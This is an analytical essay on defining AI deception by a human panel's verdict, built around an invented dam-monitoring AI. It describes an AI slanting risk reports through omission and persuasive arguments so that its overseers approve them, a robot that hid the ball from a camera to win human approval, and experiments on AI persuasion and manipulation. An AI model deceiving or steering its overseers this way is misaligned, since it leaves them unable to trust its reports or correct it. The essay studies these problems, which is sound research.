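# Defining AI deception by the verdict of a human group that the AI can persuade

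## Honesty as judged by a human group

An AI system deceives someone, in the ordinary sense, when it intentionally causes them to believe something false. Developers who want to train deception out of their systems and regulators who want to forbid it need a more exact definition, because they have to classify actual outputs as deceptive or not. One option is to count a statement as deceptive if a certain group of humans, the verifier group, would conclude that it is, perhaps after thinking it over. The group's conclusion about a statement is its verdict. The problem with this definition is that the AI being judged may be able to change the verifiers' minds.

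In an invented case, an AI monitors a dam and reports on its safety to a panel of eleven people, who decide whether the reservoir may stay full. Its latest report includes statement A, "the dam meets the safety limit", and statement B, "this report gives a fair picture of the risks". An engineer with a gauge can check A, because the limit is a figure for water pressure in the foundations, but no instrument can settle B.

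### Lying, deceiving and related terms

Everyday speech runs together several things that philosophers keep apart. All the examples in the table are invented.

| Term | Meaning | Example at the dam |
|---|---|---|
| Lying | Stating what one believes to be false so that someone will believe it | The AI takes a high reading to be correct and tells the panel that the reading was low |
| Deception | Intentionally causing a false belief, by false statements or by misleading true ones | The AI lists only the low readings, so that the panel will think there were no high ones, and the panel does |
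| Misleading by true statements | Using something true to suggest something false | "All four spring inspections found no cracks", when a fifth, in June, found one |
| Honesty | Saying only what one believes | A gauge has failed, and the AI passes on its reading in good faith |
| Truthfulness | Saying only what is true, whatever one believes | The AI passes on a correct reading that it takes to be wrong |
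| Manipulation | Influence on beliefs or choices that people hold to be illegitimate | The AI reminds a wavering member of the farmers her last cautious vote ruined, so that guilt will decide |

A person can lie without deceiving anyone, and can deceive someone without lying. *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) gives the traditional definition of lying as making a statement one believes to be false to another person, intending that person to believe it. The statement need not be false, and the listener need not believe it. In Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tells his interrogators that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He believes the comrade is elsewhere, but the comrade turns out to be there. The prisoner lied, but he did not deceive them about where the man was. Deceiving requires success, but it does not require a false statement.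 For example, John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend this week, and she answers that he has been sick with mononucleosis for the past two weeks. Her answer is true, but she had a date with him last night. Philosophers call a statement like hers a palter.

The encyclopedia also cites the philosopher Seana Shiffrin, who objects that whether a statement is a lie should not depend on how persuasive the speaker is or how credulous the listener is. Her point about lying is hard to dispute. But listeners' verdicts can depend on both persuasiveness and credulity, so anyone who lets listeners decide what counts as deception has to answer her objection.

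Manipulation is the least settled term in the table. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised 2026) sorts most accounts into three groups, which treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery, or as pressure. It adds that some philosophers think manipulation cannot be defined. One influential account defines it as hidden influence, which works well for subliminal advertising but not for guilt trips, because the target usually notices them.

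### Which false beliefs count

These terms are hard to apply to AI because deceiving takes an intention, and it is controversial whether present systems have intentions or beliefs. Even if everyone agreed that they do, a second difficulty would remain, because almost any output leaves somebody with some false belief. Suppose that statement A is true and that the AI has no ulterior purpose in making it. One member of the panel takes it to mean that the dam would survive an earthquake, which the limit does not cover. Another infers that last year's repairs worked, when in fact a dry winter lowered the pressure. A capable enough system could foresee some of these mistakes, so it would be speaking knowing that it would mislead. Counting that as deception would make almost everything such a system says deceptive, but requiring the listener to end up wrong about everything would rule out deception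 altogether.

People also simplify in ways that leave listeners with false beliefs, and others judge them by their motive. An engineer who describes a dam to schoolchildren as a big wall leaves them with a picture that is wrong in several ways, but nobody minds, because it is a step towards understanding. If she gives a buyer the same description to hide a leak, she deceives him, though he and the children may end up with identical beliefs. A definition of AI deception needs a way to distinguish these cases. The main proposals use the speaker's beliefs, the facts, or the judgment of an audience.

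Definitions based on the speaker's belief count causing a false belief as deception only if the speaker does not share that belief. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025), a paper on deception by language models under ordinary prompts, counts a model as deceiving when it deliberately hides or invents facts to make someone form or keep a belief that the model considers false. This condition may be too strict. If Michael has no idea what state a bridge is in, persuades Gertrude that it is safe, and it is in fact dangerous, many philosophers would say that he deceived her, although he never considered his claim false. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026), adapting a definition by Ward and colleagues, uses a weaker condition based on behaviour instead of belief. Under this definition, an algorithm deceives when it causes someone to accept a false proposition but does not itself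 act as though the proposition were true. An AI that reports normal pressure while opening the relief drains as it would at high pressure meets that description. Bugs and hallucinations, the confident inventions to which language models are prone, do not. Formal versions of the idea depend on a way of telling what a machine believes.

Definitions by match with the world depend on whether what was said, or what the listener came to think, is false, regardless of what the speaker believes. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) uses a definition of this kind, though it calls the concept an open question. It defines deception as behaviour that induces false beliefs and leads to outcomes that serve the system's objectives, regardless of what the system intended. Biologists treat animal signals in much the same way. *Maybe Lying Can’t Exist?!*, an essay on signalling games, works through a case where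 this approach goes wrong.

A firefly enters a patch of forest that contains a potential mate with probability 1/3, a predator with probability 1/6 and nothing of interest with probability 1/2. At first only mates flash, so a firefly that sees a flash becomes certain a mate is there. Then a predator evolves that copies the flash. When it flashes, the firefly's probability for a predator drops from 1/6 to 0 even though one is present, the predator gets a meal, and the signal is plainly deceptive. Over generations the prey adapt to the fact that a flash now means a mate or a predator at odds of two to one. The predator's flash then raises their probability for a predator from 1/6 to 1/3, which is closer to the truth. Under the definition the flash is no longer deceptive, though fireflies that follow it still get eaten. A commenter on the essay suggested fixing this by considering all the probabilities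 that drive the prey's choice, since the probability of a mate also rises, from 1/3 to 2/3, and this draws the firefly in. Even so, the case shows how much a definition based on effects can depend on what the audience has learned to expect.

### The group-verdict standard

The remaining option is to count those false beliefs that an audience, or somebody appointed to judge on its behalf, would object to. In its general form this is the group-verdict standard:

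> A statement is deceptive if and only if the verifier group would, under stated conditions, conclude that it is.

The word "would" means that the group need not meet. Most of the definition's meaning depends on the "stated conditions", which cover four choices: the group G, the question Q put to it, the group's knowledge K, and the time T at which it answers. One can write the verdict on a statement *s* as V(*s*; G, Q, K, T).

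G might be the panel of eleven, or eleven dam engineers, or eleven people who live downstream. G also has to include a rule for combining individual opinions into one verdict. If, hypothetically, seven members think statement B is deceptive and four do not, B is deceptive under majority rule but not under a rule that requires unanimity.

Q matters because the same person can give different answers to "Was B false?", "Did B leave you with a wrong impression of the risks?" and "Would you have wanted the AI to write the report differently?" Asking only "Was B deceptive?" leaves the members to use their own idea of deception, which is one reason critics call the standard circular.

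K can be the report alone, the report and the raw gauge readings, or those plus the drafts that the AI discarded. T can be the evening of the report, a month later, or the end of the first flood season. Suppose one of the eleven members calls B deceptive that evening, having seen only the report, and eight do a month later, having also seen the raw readings. Both counts are correct, because they use different settings of K and T. "B is deceptive by the group's verdict" has no definite meaning until somebody fixes all four settings.

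The closest published definition is in Tarsney's *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* (2024). He calls a statement deceptive with respect to a question if it tends to move its addressee's beliefs about that question further from those she would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, in which she has seen all the relevant information available to humanity and has had adequate time to deliberate. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a panel member is 60 per cent confident that the dam is safe and would endorse 40 per cent under those conditions. A statement that raises her confidence to 75 per cent is deceptive. A statement that lowers it to 10 per cent is also deceptive, because it leaves her 30 points away from 40 per cent when she started only 20 away. Unlike the group-verdict standard, Tarsney's test applies to each addressee separately and relies on what she would believe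 about the dam, not on her judgement of whether the statement was deceptive.

### The proposal of 2021

In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) set out an early and detailed plan for having judges assess AI statements. They wanted rules for truthfulness rather than honesty. Checking honesty means finding out what a system believes, which they thought very difficult for an arbitrary AI. An honesty rule also leaves a loophole. If a system gains by saying something false but is allowed to say only what it believes, training may push it into believing the falsehood.

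Since no speaker avoids every error, they targeted "negligent falsehoods", statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that contemporary AI systems could feasibly have recognised as such. On one version of the test, human evaluators and a set of benchmark AI systems each score a statement's accuracy between 0 and 1, and the statement is a negligent falsehood if both scores fall below a threshold. If the threshold were 0.3, for example, a claim would be a negligent falsehood if the evaluators scored it 0.1 and the benchmark systems scored it 0.2. If the benchmark systems scored it 0.7 instead, the claim would still probably be false, but it would not be a negligent falsehood because a contemporary AI could not have been expected to recognise the error.

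Even this standard depends partly on listeners. Where a statement is ambiguous, Evans and colleagues would weight the accuracy of each reading by how likely a listener is to understand the statement that way. To use invented figures, if the AI had written only "the dam is safe", and 80 per cent of listeners took this to be about floods (accuracy 0.95) and 20 per cent about earthquakes (accuracy 0.10), the score would be 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.78.

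Two kinds of body would apply the rules. Certification bodies would test systems before release, and adjudication bodies would rule on challenged statements. Evans and colleagues left open whether these bodies should consist of a few experts, a dispersed crowd on the model of Wikipedia or a prediction market, or AI systems working with people. For the rare thorough investigation, they suggested expert panels or juries of randomly chosen people with enough time to learn about the issue. Less intensive procedures would handle everything else by predicting what a thorough investigation would find. This plan closely resembles a group-verdict standard, since everyday rulings would forecast a verdict that the group usually never gives. But Evans and colleagues expected the judges to err and wanted rulings to stay provisional and open to outside evidence, so a verdict would not make a statement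 true or false.

They proposed a different check for true statements that mislead. A user could ask a follow-up question such as "Would the AI Auditors judge that you were misleading me?" The auditors would be an independent firm with a public record of past judgments, and a truthful AI would have to predict their verdict correctly.

They worried mainly that a body with authority over what counts as true could be captured and used for propaganda or censorship, for instance if a government appointed sympathetic judges and later rulings then relied on the early ones. They proposed letting AI systems say almost anything with suitable caveats, and considered having several bodies instead of one, but conceded that having more bodies gives more chances for one to be captured. They mostly had political captors in mind. They also saw a separate problem with AI systems that understand a subject better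 than their evaluators do. The evaluators must either penalise claims they cannot check, and lose the benefit of the system's knowledge, or accept those claims, and let the system lie freely. In 2021 they could still write that a group of human experts outperformed AI on almost all questions.

So far as published work shows, nobody has set up an adjudication body of the kind they described. Later discussion has been about definitions instead. Tarsney objected that follow-up questions are a weak safeguard, because readers of an advertisement cannot ask any, a trusting user may not think to, and a capable AI might steer people away from the right ones. He thinks AI needs a standard that covers misleading truths directly.

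### Why the standard attracts people

The approach is appealing partly because evaluators can put a statement to people without having to settle whether the AI has beliefs, or find them. This advantage may shrink, since Tarsney noted in 2024 that work on lie detection for language models was making substantial progress. The approach also has a drawback, because a panel that looks only at how a statement misled it will treat an honest malfunction and a calculated omission alike. Tarsney accepts this because he thinks an AI that can persuade voters to back an authoritarian is dangerous regardless of what goes on inside it.

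The standard also covers statements that a rule against falsehoods allows. The line about four clean spring inspections is true, but a panel that later learns of the fifth inspection can easily say what was wrong with the line.

If deception means leading people away from the truth, or from what the evidence supports, an AI could hide evidence of a vaccine's side effects so that people reach the justified conclusion that vaccines are generally safe, without deceiving anyone. Tarsney thinks we should not approve of AI systems that treat people this way, because in practice they would promote the beliefs and values of their developers or regulators. Defining deception by what the people concerned would endorse rules out such treatment.

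It hardly matters who has the last word on statement A, because if eleven people wrongly conclude that the dam meets the limit, an engineer can show them the gauge. Statement B can't be checked by measurement. Whether a picture of the risks is fair depends on what its readers needed to know and how heavily they would weigh each danger, so their own judgment is about the best guide anyone has. But the panel learned most of what it knows about the risks from the AI's report.

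## Why the definition may be circular

If a panel learns about a dam from an AI's report and then rules on whether the report was fair, its reasoning seems circular. The charge of circularity covers three separate faults that need different remedies.

### Three kinds of circle

In a definitional circle, as logic textbooks describe it, the term being defined appears in its own definition. The conditions placed on the group's verdict can create such a circle without saying so, by in effect defining a deceptive statement as one that a group would call deceptive provided nobody had deceived the group. Suppose the dam panel's rules say that members must reach their verdict "free from manipulation". To apply the rule, someone has to know which of the AI's influences were manipulative. On one common account, manipulation is trickery, which is close to deception, so the definitions of deception and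 manipulation depend on each other. Logicians count this as circular too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Definitions* uses "circular definition" to include systems of definitions that depend on one another.

In the causal circle, the statement being judged influences the verdict. The panel can't judge statement B, "this report gives a fair picture of the risks", without reading the report, and reading it shapes the members' idea of the risks. Some of this influence is unavoidable and harmless, just as a juror in an advertising case has to look at the advertisement. It becomes a problem when a statement changes the standard readers judge it by. If the report persuades a member that small cracks are normal in old concrete, she won't see a missing crack survey as an omission.

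Philosophers of colour face the reverse problem, in which the conditions needed for judging can change the thing being judged. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities*, which sets out Crispin Wright's work, describes a red chameleon on a green carpet in a dark room. An observer needs good light to judge its colour, but when the light comes on, the chameleon turns green. Wright applies the definition only when the conditions hold, so that if the light is good, the chameleon is red if and only if the observer judges it red. The definition then does not classify chameleons in the dark. One could similarly say that if the panel's members are fit to judge, B is deceptive if and only if they conclude that it is. But this leaves B unclassified whenever the AI has made them unfit to judge, which is when a classification would be most useful.

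In the evidential circle, the group checks the AI's statements against information the AI supplies. Members who doubt B ask the AI for the gauge readings and whether anything is missing, then rely on its answers. An engineer with her own gauge can break this circle for statement A, "the dam meets the safety limit". For B, she would have to go through the archive and work out what the report left out. That would take access and a lot of money, but it is logically possible.

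### The collapse argument

The causal circle leads to the most serious objection to the group-verdict standard:

1. A statement is non-deceptive if and only if the verifier group would, under the stated conditions, conclude that it is non-deceptive.
2. An AI can change what the group would conclude under those conditions.
3. It can do so for some statements that leave people with false beliefs.
4. So those statements are non-deceptive by definition.
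5. So an AI selected for good verdicts gains as much from persuading the group as from being accurate.

The first premise assumes that the group has to answer yes or no. If the group may also fail to reach a conclusion, the AI can more easily avoid being judged deceptive. Under the standard, a statement is deceptive only if the group concludes that it is, so the AI would be cleared if it merely confused the group.

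The dam example, with invented figures, illustrates the argument. Suppose the panel "accepts" a report when it concludes that the report is not deceptive. It accepts an accurate report 90 per cent of the time, because a few members live below the dam and tend to reject bad news. It accepts a slanted report, which leaves out the high readings, only 30 per cent of the time, because members often notice the gap. If the AI adds an argument that the omissions do not matter, because the high readings came from old gauges and printing them would only cause alarm, the panel accepts the slanted report 92 per cent of the time.

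Suppose the developers train the AI by giving it one point for each accepted report. The accurate report earns 0.90 points on average and the slanted one without the argument earns 0.30, so training strongly favours accuracy while these are the only options. Once the AI can produce the argument, adding it raises the slanted report's average to 0.92. The lead of 0.02 is small, but over enough reports training can shift the AI towards the slanted report, and nothing else in the scoring favours accuracy.

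A defender of the standard can attack premise 2 by choosing better conditions. The panel could see the raw readings, wait a month and meet without the AI. If an argument still convinces the members under these conditions, perhaps it is a good argument, and we would want an honest AI to be able to change people's minds with good arguments. This defense is partly right, but only experiments on persuasion can show whether a capable AI could still shift the verdict under concrete conditions such as a date and a list of documents. The defender could instead stipulate that the AI has not manipulated the panel. That makes premise 2 false by definition, but it also makes the definition of deception circular again.

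A subtler objection to premise 3 is that the group was consulted to find out which false beliefs count. If the panel hears the argument about old gauges and concludes that the missing readings don't matter, the critic seems to need some other standard to say that they do. But premise 3 only requires that people end up with false beliefs, which can be checked without a vote. If the members come away thinking that no gauge has passed the limit this year, when two have, the test under the definition in *AI Deception* is whether they act on that false belief in a way that benefits the system, regardless of the panel's opinion of the report.

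The definition in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* also covers deception by omission and by true statements, and it separates deception from persuasion. It can therefore be used to tell whether the AI's added argument is deceptive. Suppose the old gauges are reliable and the AI persuades the panel that they are not. The AI has deceived the panel if it uses those gauges for its own pressure estimates, but if it also ignores them when it runs the dam, it has passed on its own mistake. The objection to premise 3 still has some force for questions that neither instruments nor the AI's conduct can settle, such as how much alarm a given reading deserves.

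One objection to the final step is that an accurate AI can argue too. If an accurate report with a good explanation would win acceptance 97 per cent of the time (another invented figure), accurate reporting again has the higher acceptance rate. True claims usually have more evidence behind them, so they should often be easier to defend, at least before a panel that can check some of the evidence. "As much" in step 5 is therefore too strong as a general claim. The argument does establish the weaker claim that training for good verdicts rewards persuasion wherever persuasion is the easier way to get them.

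That can happen without the AI planning it. Evans and colleagues describe a system that chooses the statements that best fit some criterion. If the criterion doesn't include truth, the system can produce very damaging falsehoods without intending to deceive. They warn that training on clicks, for example, could produce such falsehoods without the developers' knowledge.

*Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), a paper on how the law should define AI manipulation, describes a system that developers trained with human feedback to pick up a ball. The system learned to block the camera's view of the ball with its hand, which gave a false impression of success. The training rewarded only the approval of human judges, and they approved what they saw on the screen. A second camera would have exposed the trick, but there is no similar independent check on whether a risk report is fair.

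### Does the verdict make a statement deceptive?

That leaves premise 1. Many people who favor the idea of a verifier group would say they never meant it in the way the argument requires. "If and only if" means that deception and the verdict go together, but it doesn't specify which explains the other.

Plato's *Euthyphro* contains the same ambiguity. Socrates and Euthyphro agree that an action is pious if and only if the gods love it. Euthyphro thinks the gods' love makes it pious, while Socrates thinks the gods love it because it is already pious. *Response Dependence* points out the same ambiguity in theories that tie the rightness of an action to the response it would cause under ideal conditions. In Wright's terms, a judgment may determine which things have a quality, or it may only track them.

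On the constitutive reading of the group-verdict standard, B is deceptive because the panel would conclude that it is, so the panel cannot be wrong. On the evidential reading, the panel's conclusion is a sign that B is deceptive, but it can mislead. The table applies both readings to the invented figures, for 100 reports of each kind. The last column assumes that the slanted reports are deceptive and the accurate ones are not.

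| Report | Accepted by the panel | Deceptive, on the constitutive reading | Wrong verdicts, on the evidential reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 90 | 10 | 10 |
| Slanted | 30 | 70 | 30 |
| Slanted, with the argument | 92 | 8 | 92 |

On the constitutive reading, slanted reports with the argument are the least deceptive of the three kinds, and ten of the accurate reports are deceptive because some members disliked the news. This is the collapse that step 4 describes. On the evidential reading, step 4 does not follow, because the 92 slanted reports that the panel accepted are still deceptive and the panel was wrong about them.

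The evidential reading has a problem of its own, because a verdict may be worth little as evidence. Suppose half of 200 reports are accurate and half are slanted. Without the added argument, an accepted report has a 75 per cent chance of being accurate (90 out of 120). If every slanted report comes with the argument, the chance falls to 49 per cent (90 out of 182), so an outsider learns almost nothing from acceptance. A rejected report is now slightly more likely to be accurate than slanted (10 out of 18).

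Evans and colleagues are clearly on the evidential side, because they expected their judges to err. But their wording blurs the distinction between false statements and suspected ones. Their list of definitions gives the key term as "negligent (suspected-)falsehood", and critics of the plan have objected to treating the two as interchangeable. Whether a statement is false depends on the world, while whether it is suspected of being false depends on the standard somebody applies to it, so either can occur without the other.

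Adjudicators can penalise only what they suspect. Training an AI to satisfy them may make it say fewer false things, or it may make its false statements look less suspicious. Likewise, the statements that deceive can differ from those a panel judges deceptive. So on the evidential reading, the incentive in step 5 remains, although the collapse in step 4 does not occur. Someone who takes this reading can say that the panel was wrong and look for better evidence, which is impossible on the constitutive reading because the panel's verdict is what makes a statement deceptive.

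On the evidential reading, the group's verdict is evidence of something, but the standard no longer specifies what. For A, it is evidence about water pressure, but for B, nobody had a better account of fairness than the readers' own judgment. A defender of the standard should probably still accept this reading, because it keeps the verdict as a useful test. But the verdict would no longer define deception, so someone would still have to.

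### When a circular definition does no harm

Circularity alone does not ruin a definition. Colour is the usual example of something that human judgment might determine. On Wright's account, a thing is red if and only if people with normal eyesight, looking attentively in ordinary daylight, judge that it is red. "Red" appears on both sides, but Wright is asking whether these judgments determine what is red or merely detect it, not teaching the word to someone who doesn't know it.

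Wright sets four tests for this. Anyone who has the concept must be able to see, without an experiment, that judgment and quality go together. The conditions for judging must be specific, which rules out "whatever it takes to get the colour right", and they must not presuppose what colour the thing is. Finally, there must be no better explanation of why judgment and quality match. Wright's standard light is the light outdoors, out of shadow, at noon on a cloudy summer's day, which anyone can find without knowing the colour of anything. Colour passes all four tests, but shape does not, because we trust a ruler over the eye and only experience can show that the two usually agree.

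Statement A behaves like shape, since the gauge settles the matter when the panel disagrees with it. B is a better candidate for the constitutive reading, but the conditions for judging it are hard to state. "Eleven people with the raw readings and a month to think" is specific enough. "Eleven people with all the relevant readings" presupposes an answer, because whether the report is fair depends largely on which readings are relevant. "Eleven people whom nobody has misled" is a whatever-it-takes condition.

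Wright faced a similar problem with intentions. A person normally knows what she intends, as long as she isn't deceiving herself. But there are endless ways to deceive oneself, and a condition that excludes them all makes the claim trivial. He therefore dropped the condition and presumed that people are not deceiving themselves unless there is evidence that they are. The presumption is reasonable because someone who misjudges her own intentions tends to act in ways that reveal the mistake.

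Presuming that nobody has misled the panel unless there are signs of it would protect the AI systems that most need checking, because the better an AI is at persuasion, the fewer signs it leaves. A panel that has accepted the argument about old gauges will keep the reservoir full and stop asking about the high readings, just as it would if the argument were sound.

Another idea from the colour debate is to tie the definition to people as they actually are. If everyone went colour-blind tomorrow, grass would still be green, because the judgments that count are those of observers with our present eyesight. Deception could likewise be defined by the panel's present standards, whatever the AI does to those standards later. This would prevent future erosion, but it would also prevent the panel from revising its standards when it learns something that ought to change them. It would also come too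 late if the AI had already been writing the reports for years.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Simon Blackburn thinks that morality differs from colour here. If everyone came to believe that maltreating animals was permissible, it would still be wrong, and people would have got worse. If a panel stopped minding about omissions, most of us would likewise say the panel had got worse, which suggests that we do not ordinarily think a group's verdict determines what counts as deception.

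Anil Gupta and Nuel Belnap offer a more general defence of circular definitions in their revision theory. *Truth and Circular Definitions*, Orilia and Varzi's review of their book, describes them as holding that many central concepts are circular by nature. Gupta and Belnap treat a circular definition as a rule for improving guesses about which things the concept applies to. One starts with a guess, works out what the definition implies given that guess, takes the result as a new guess, and repeats.

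Some cases settle down. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Revision Theory of Truth* (1995) works through three sentences that refer to one another, here renamed X, Y and Z:

- X: "Y is true or Z is true."
- Y: "X is true."
- Z: "X is not true."

Whatever one guesses at the start, after three rounds X and Y come out true and Z does not, and further rounds change nothing. By contrast, the liar sentence, "this sentence is not true", flips at every round. The truth-teller, "this sentence is true", keeps whichever value one guesses at the start.

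Panel verdicts can follow all of these patterns if the members' opinion of the AI affects how they read its next argument. With A, trusting and suspicious panels both end up at the figure on the gauge. B can behave like the truth-teller sentence. A trusting panel believes the argument about old gauges, finds the report fair and concludes that its trust was justified. A suspicious panel treats the same argument as an excuse, finds the report slanted and concludes that its suspicion was justified. Both outcomes are stable, so the result depends on the panel's initial opinion of the AI, which the AI can influence, for instance by reporting scrupulously on small matters for a year. A panel can also behave like the liar sentence if it treats its own acceptance as a sign of manipulation. It accepts the report, becomes suspicious and rejects it, then sees no sign of manipulation in the rejection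 and accepts the report again.

A circular definition of deception would do little harm if the panel reached the same verdict from any starting point. It becomes dangerous when several verdicts are stable and the AI can steer the panel towards one of them. Colour judgements don't have this problem, because a tomato cannot influence the people judging it. A grocer might hang a red lamp over pale tomatoes, but customers can take one outside to check its colour. The AI, however, can change the panel members' own sense of what a fair report contains, and that change stays with them wherever they go.

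### Who decides which influences are legitimate?

The panel could try to protect itself by deciding which of the AI's influences on it were acceptable. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, argues against a similar move for a whole society, where AI systems would be given the combined values of the people they serve. He defines manipulation as any action that changes those combined values so that the resulting choice suits whoever took the action. This can include propaganda and genocide, but also teaching ethics and campaigning for women's right to vote. Designers therefore need a standard to separate good manipulation from bad.

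Baum argues that designers cannot get that standard from society's combined values, because the standard affects what those combined values are. He had already made the same point about whose values to count, how to measure them and how to combine them. Designers have to make these choices before there is any result to appeal to. In his most extreme example, someone kills everybody who disagrees with him. An AI that follows the values of everyone currently alive would then adopt the killer's values, because nobody who disagreed would be left.

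The same reasoning applies to the panel. If the AI has persuaded the members that its methods of persuasion are fair, they will only repeat what it told them when asked whether the methods are fair. But the word "cannot" needs a qualification, which Baum's own suggestions provide. He lists three grounds for calling a manipulation bad: an existing process of collective choice opposes it, it worsens the choices about counting, measuring and combining, or it is wrong under an ethical theory that does not depend on anyone's vote. The first ground does draw on society's values, as when a democracy has outlawed killing, but it avoids the circle when the law came before the manipulation.

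A panel could similarly adopt a rule in January that every report must list all readings above the limit, then apply it in June to an AI that had since persuaded most members that the rule was pointless. The standard would come from the group's own earlier values. This works only if the January rule was sound, and the AI may have influenced that rule too. Baum makes a related point about an authoritarian country whose laws never came from its people. There, the first ground gives no basis for condemning the killer, the second may not either, and only an independent ethical theory does.

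Baum also considers a hybrid, in which an AI mainly pursues total welfare and follows society's values wherever doing so reduces welfare only slightly. The equivalent at the dam would be a rule about listing high readings that no vote could suspend, with the panel judging everything else. He warns that people can manipulate any framework at the design stage, including those that ignore public opinion. An AI that gains from slanted reports would also gain from influencing whoever drafts the rule.

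## How far AI can move a group's verdict

The collapse argument works only if an AI can change what the verifier group would conclude, and the argument is strongest if the AI can do this whether or not it tells the truth. Researchers have tested both points, but mostly by measuring how far a conversation moves people's opinions on policy or their answers to quiz questions. Very few have asked people whether an AI deceived them.

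### How much a conversation changes people's minds

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in four experiments on 6,923 people. In three of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed the proposal by text with a person or an AI for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

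The AI systems, which included versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, raised agreement by about 13 points compared with the control chat. Ordinary crowd workers raised it by 4.7 points and professional canvassers by 6.9. Elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, raised it by 8.3, although they had chosen the topics, done about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000.

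AI's effect on a verdict depends on how many people change sides. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human, depending on the kind of human persuader. If the dam panel were split six to five against a report, and the AI persuaded three of the six without losing any of the five, the vote would become eight to three in the report's favour.

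Much of the AI's advantage seems to come from how much text it produces. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. But those debaters still moved people by nearly 10 points, so a panel that limited its AI to short, slow answers would make it less persuasive but not harmless.

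The effect also faded from 12.9 points to 1.9 when Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with 2,782 of the participants five to ten months later, so it matters a good deal when the group gives its verdict. The researchers did not test whether further conversations would sustain the effect, and an AI that reports on a dam every week has many chances to repeat itself. The participants were also volunteers talking to strangers, and policy proposals have no agreed right answer, so some of the change may have come from people learning things they were glad to know.

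*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) reports nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Some participants talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had covert instructions to argue for one side of a policy question, one of two investment funds or one of two food supplements. The control group turned over cards printed with arguments for one side, so the difference between the groups shows what talking to the AI adds to reading a slanted case.

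On investments, talking to Gemini changed people's verdicts much more often than reading the cards did. The researchers found that, among people who started on the opposite side, 62 per cent crossed the midpoint of the scale after talking to Gemini, against 35 per cent after reading the cards. On policy the figures were 46 and 31 per cent. On supplements Gemini did no better than the cards, with 41 per cent against 46. The Gemini figures are all for a version that was given a side to argue for but told not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation.

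Another version had explicit instructions to use manipulative techniques such as appeals to guilt and false urgency. It did better on supplements, where 55 per cent switched. The researchers counted the techniques on policy questions and found them in 30.3 per cent of this version's responses and 8.8 per cent of the other's, but the two versions changed minds about equally often there. A panel that watched for guilt trips and false urgency could therefore miss much of what was persuading it.

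The funds and supplements were fictitious, and results varied so much between subject areas and countries that Akbulut and colleagues warn against generalizing from one to another. They also tested people individually in private chats, not in groups. Even so, the two sets of experiments strongly suggest that an AI can persuade enough people to change a close vote, at least in the short run.

### Does the truth have an advantage?

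An AI's skill at persuasion can move people towards wrong answers as well as right ones. This matters because a defender of the group-verdict standard can argue that true claims are easier to defend, so persuasion will usually help the truth. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) reports experiments with quiz questions, for which the researchers knew the right answers. People who took the quiz alone got 70.2 per cent of the answers right. Human persuaders with an incentive to mislead them lowered this to 62.4 per cent, and the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet lowered it further. When both argued for the right answers, Claude also raised scores by more than the human persuaders did.

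Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had AI systems argue for or against conspiracy theories. They conclude that people are not inherently better at resisting an AI that misleads them than one that informs them. But arguing against a conspiracy theory produced more of the large changes in belief, and it improved the mock social media posts that participants wrote, whereas arguing for one had little effect on the posts. Later corrections reversed the false beliefs. When the researchers told the AI to give only accurate information, it became far worse at promoting conspiracies. The same instruction would do less to stop an AI from misleading people about statement B, "this report gives a fair picture of the risks", because a slanted report can consist entirely of accurate readings.

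The participants in these experiments had little chance to learn how reliable the AI was. A panel that works with one AI for years might learn to discount what it says. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them, one at a time, with the same assistant. In the first four discussions, the assistant always argued for the right answer, always for the wrong one, or for each half the time, depending on the participant's group. In the fifth, it could argue for either answer regardless of its record, so the researchers could see how much the record mattered.

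When the researchers revealed the right answer after every conversation, the rate at which people trusted assistants was 67 per cent for those with a record of being right and 21 per cent for those with a record of being wrong. Without that feedback, assistants with the bad record persuaded people 48 per cent of the time and those with the good record 38 per cent. Jones and colleagues treat the two groups of assistants as equally persuasive without feedback, so the result suggests that people cannot tell a good adviser from a bad one by conversation alone, not that falsehoods were more persuasive.

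At the dam, the panel gets feedback on statement A, "the dam meets the safety limit", whenever the engineer reads her gauge. An AI that lied about A would soon lose the panel's trust. The panel gets no such feedback on B, so it is like the participants who never saw the answers.

Accuracy on A could even help an AI that slants B. In the first of the experiments, on 123 psychology students, some assistants gave four accurate answers and then argued for a false one. They shifted people's confidence towards the falsehood by 46.1 on the researchers' measure, compared with 23.3 for assistants that had been right only half the time. The comparison covers 45 conversations, and the questions were all of the same general kind, so it is weak evidence about an AI that builds trust with accurate gauge readings and then slants a risk assessment.

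Jones and colleagues may also have put true answers at a disadvantage by picking questions that people tend to get wrong. In a trial run, participants scored 47 per cent, slightly below chance. True answers became more persuasive than false ones when participants were already very confident. A panel that includes experienced dam engineers might therefore resist a false claim better than the students did, at least on matters the engineers know well.

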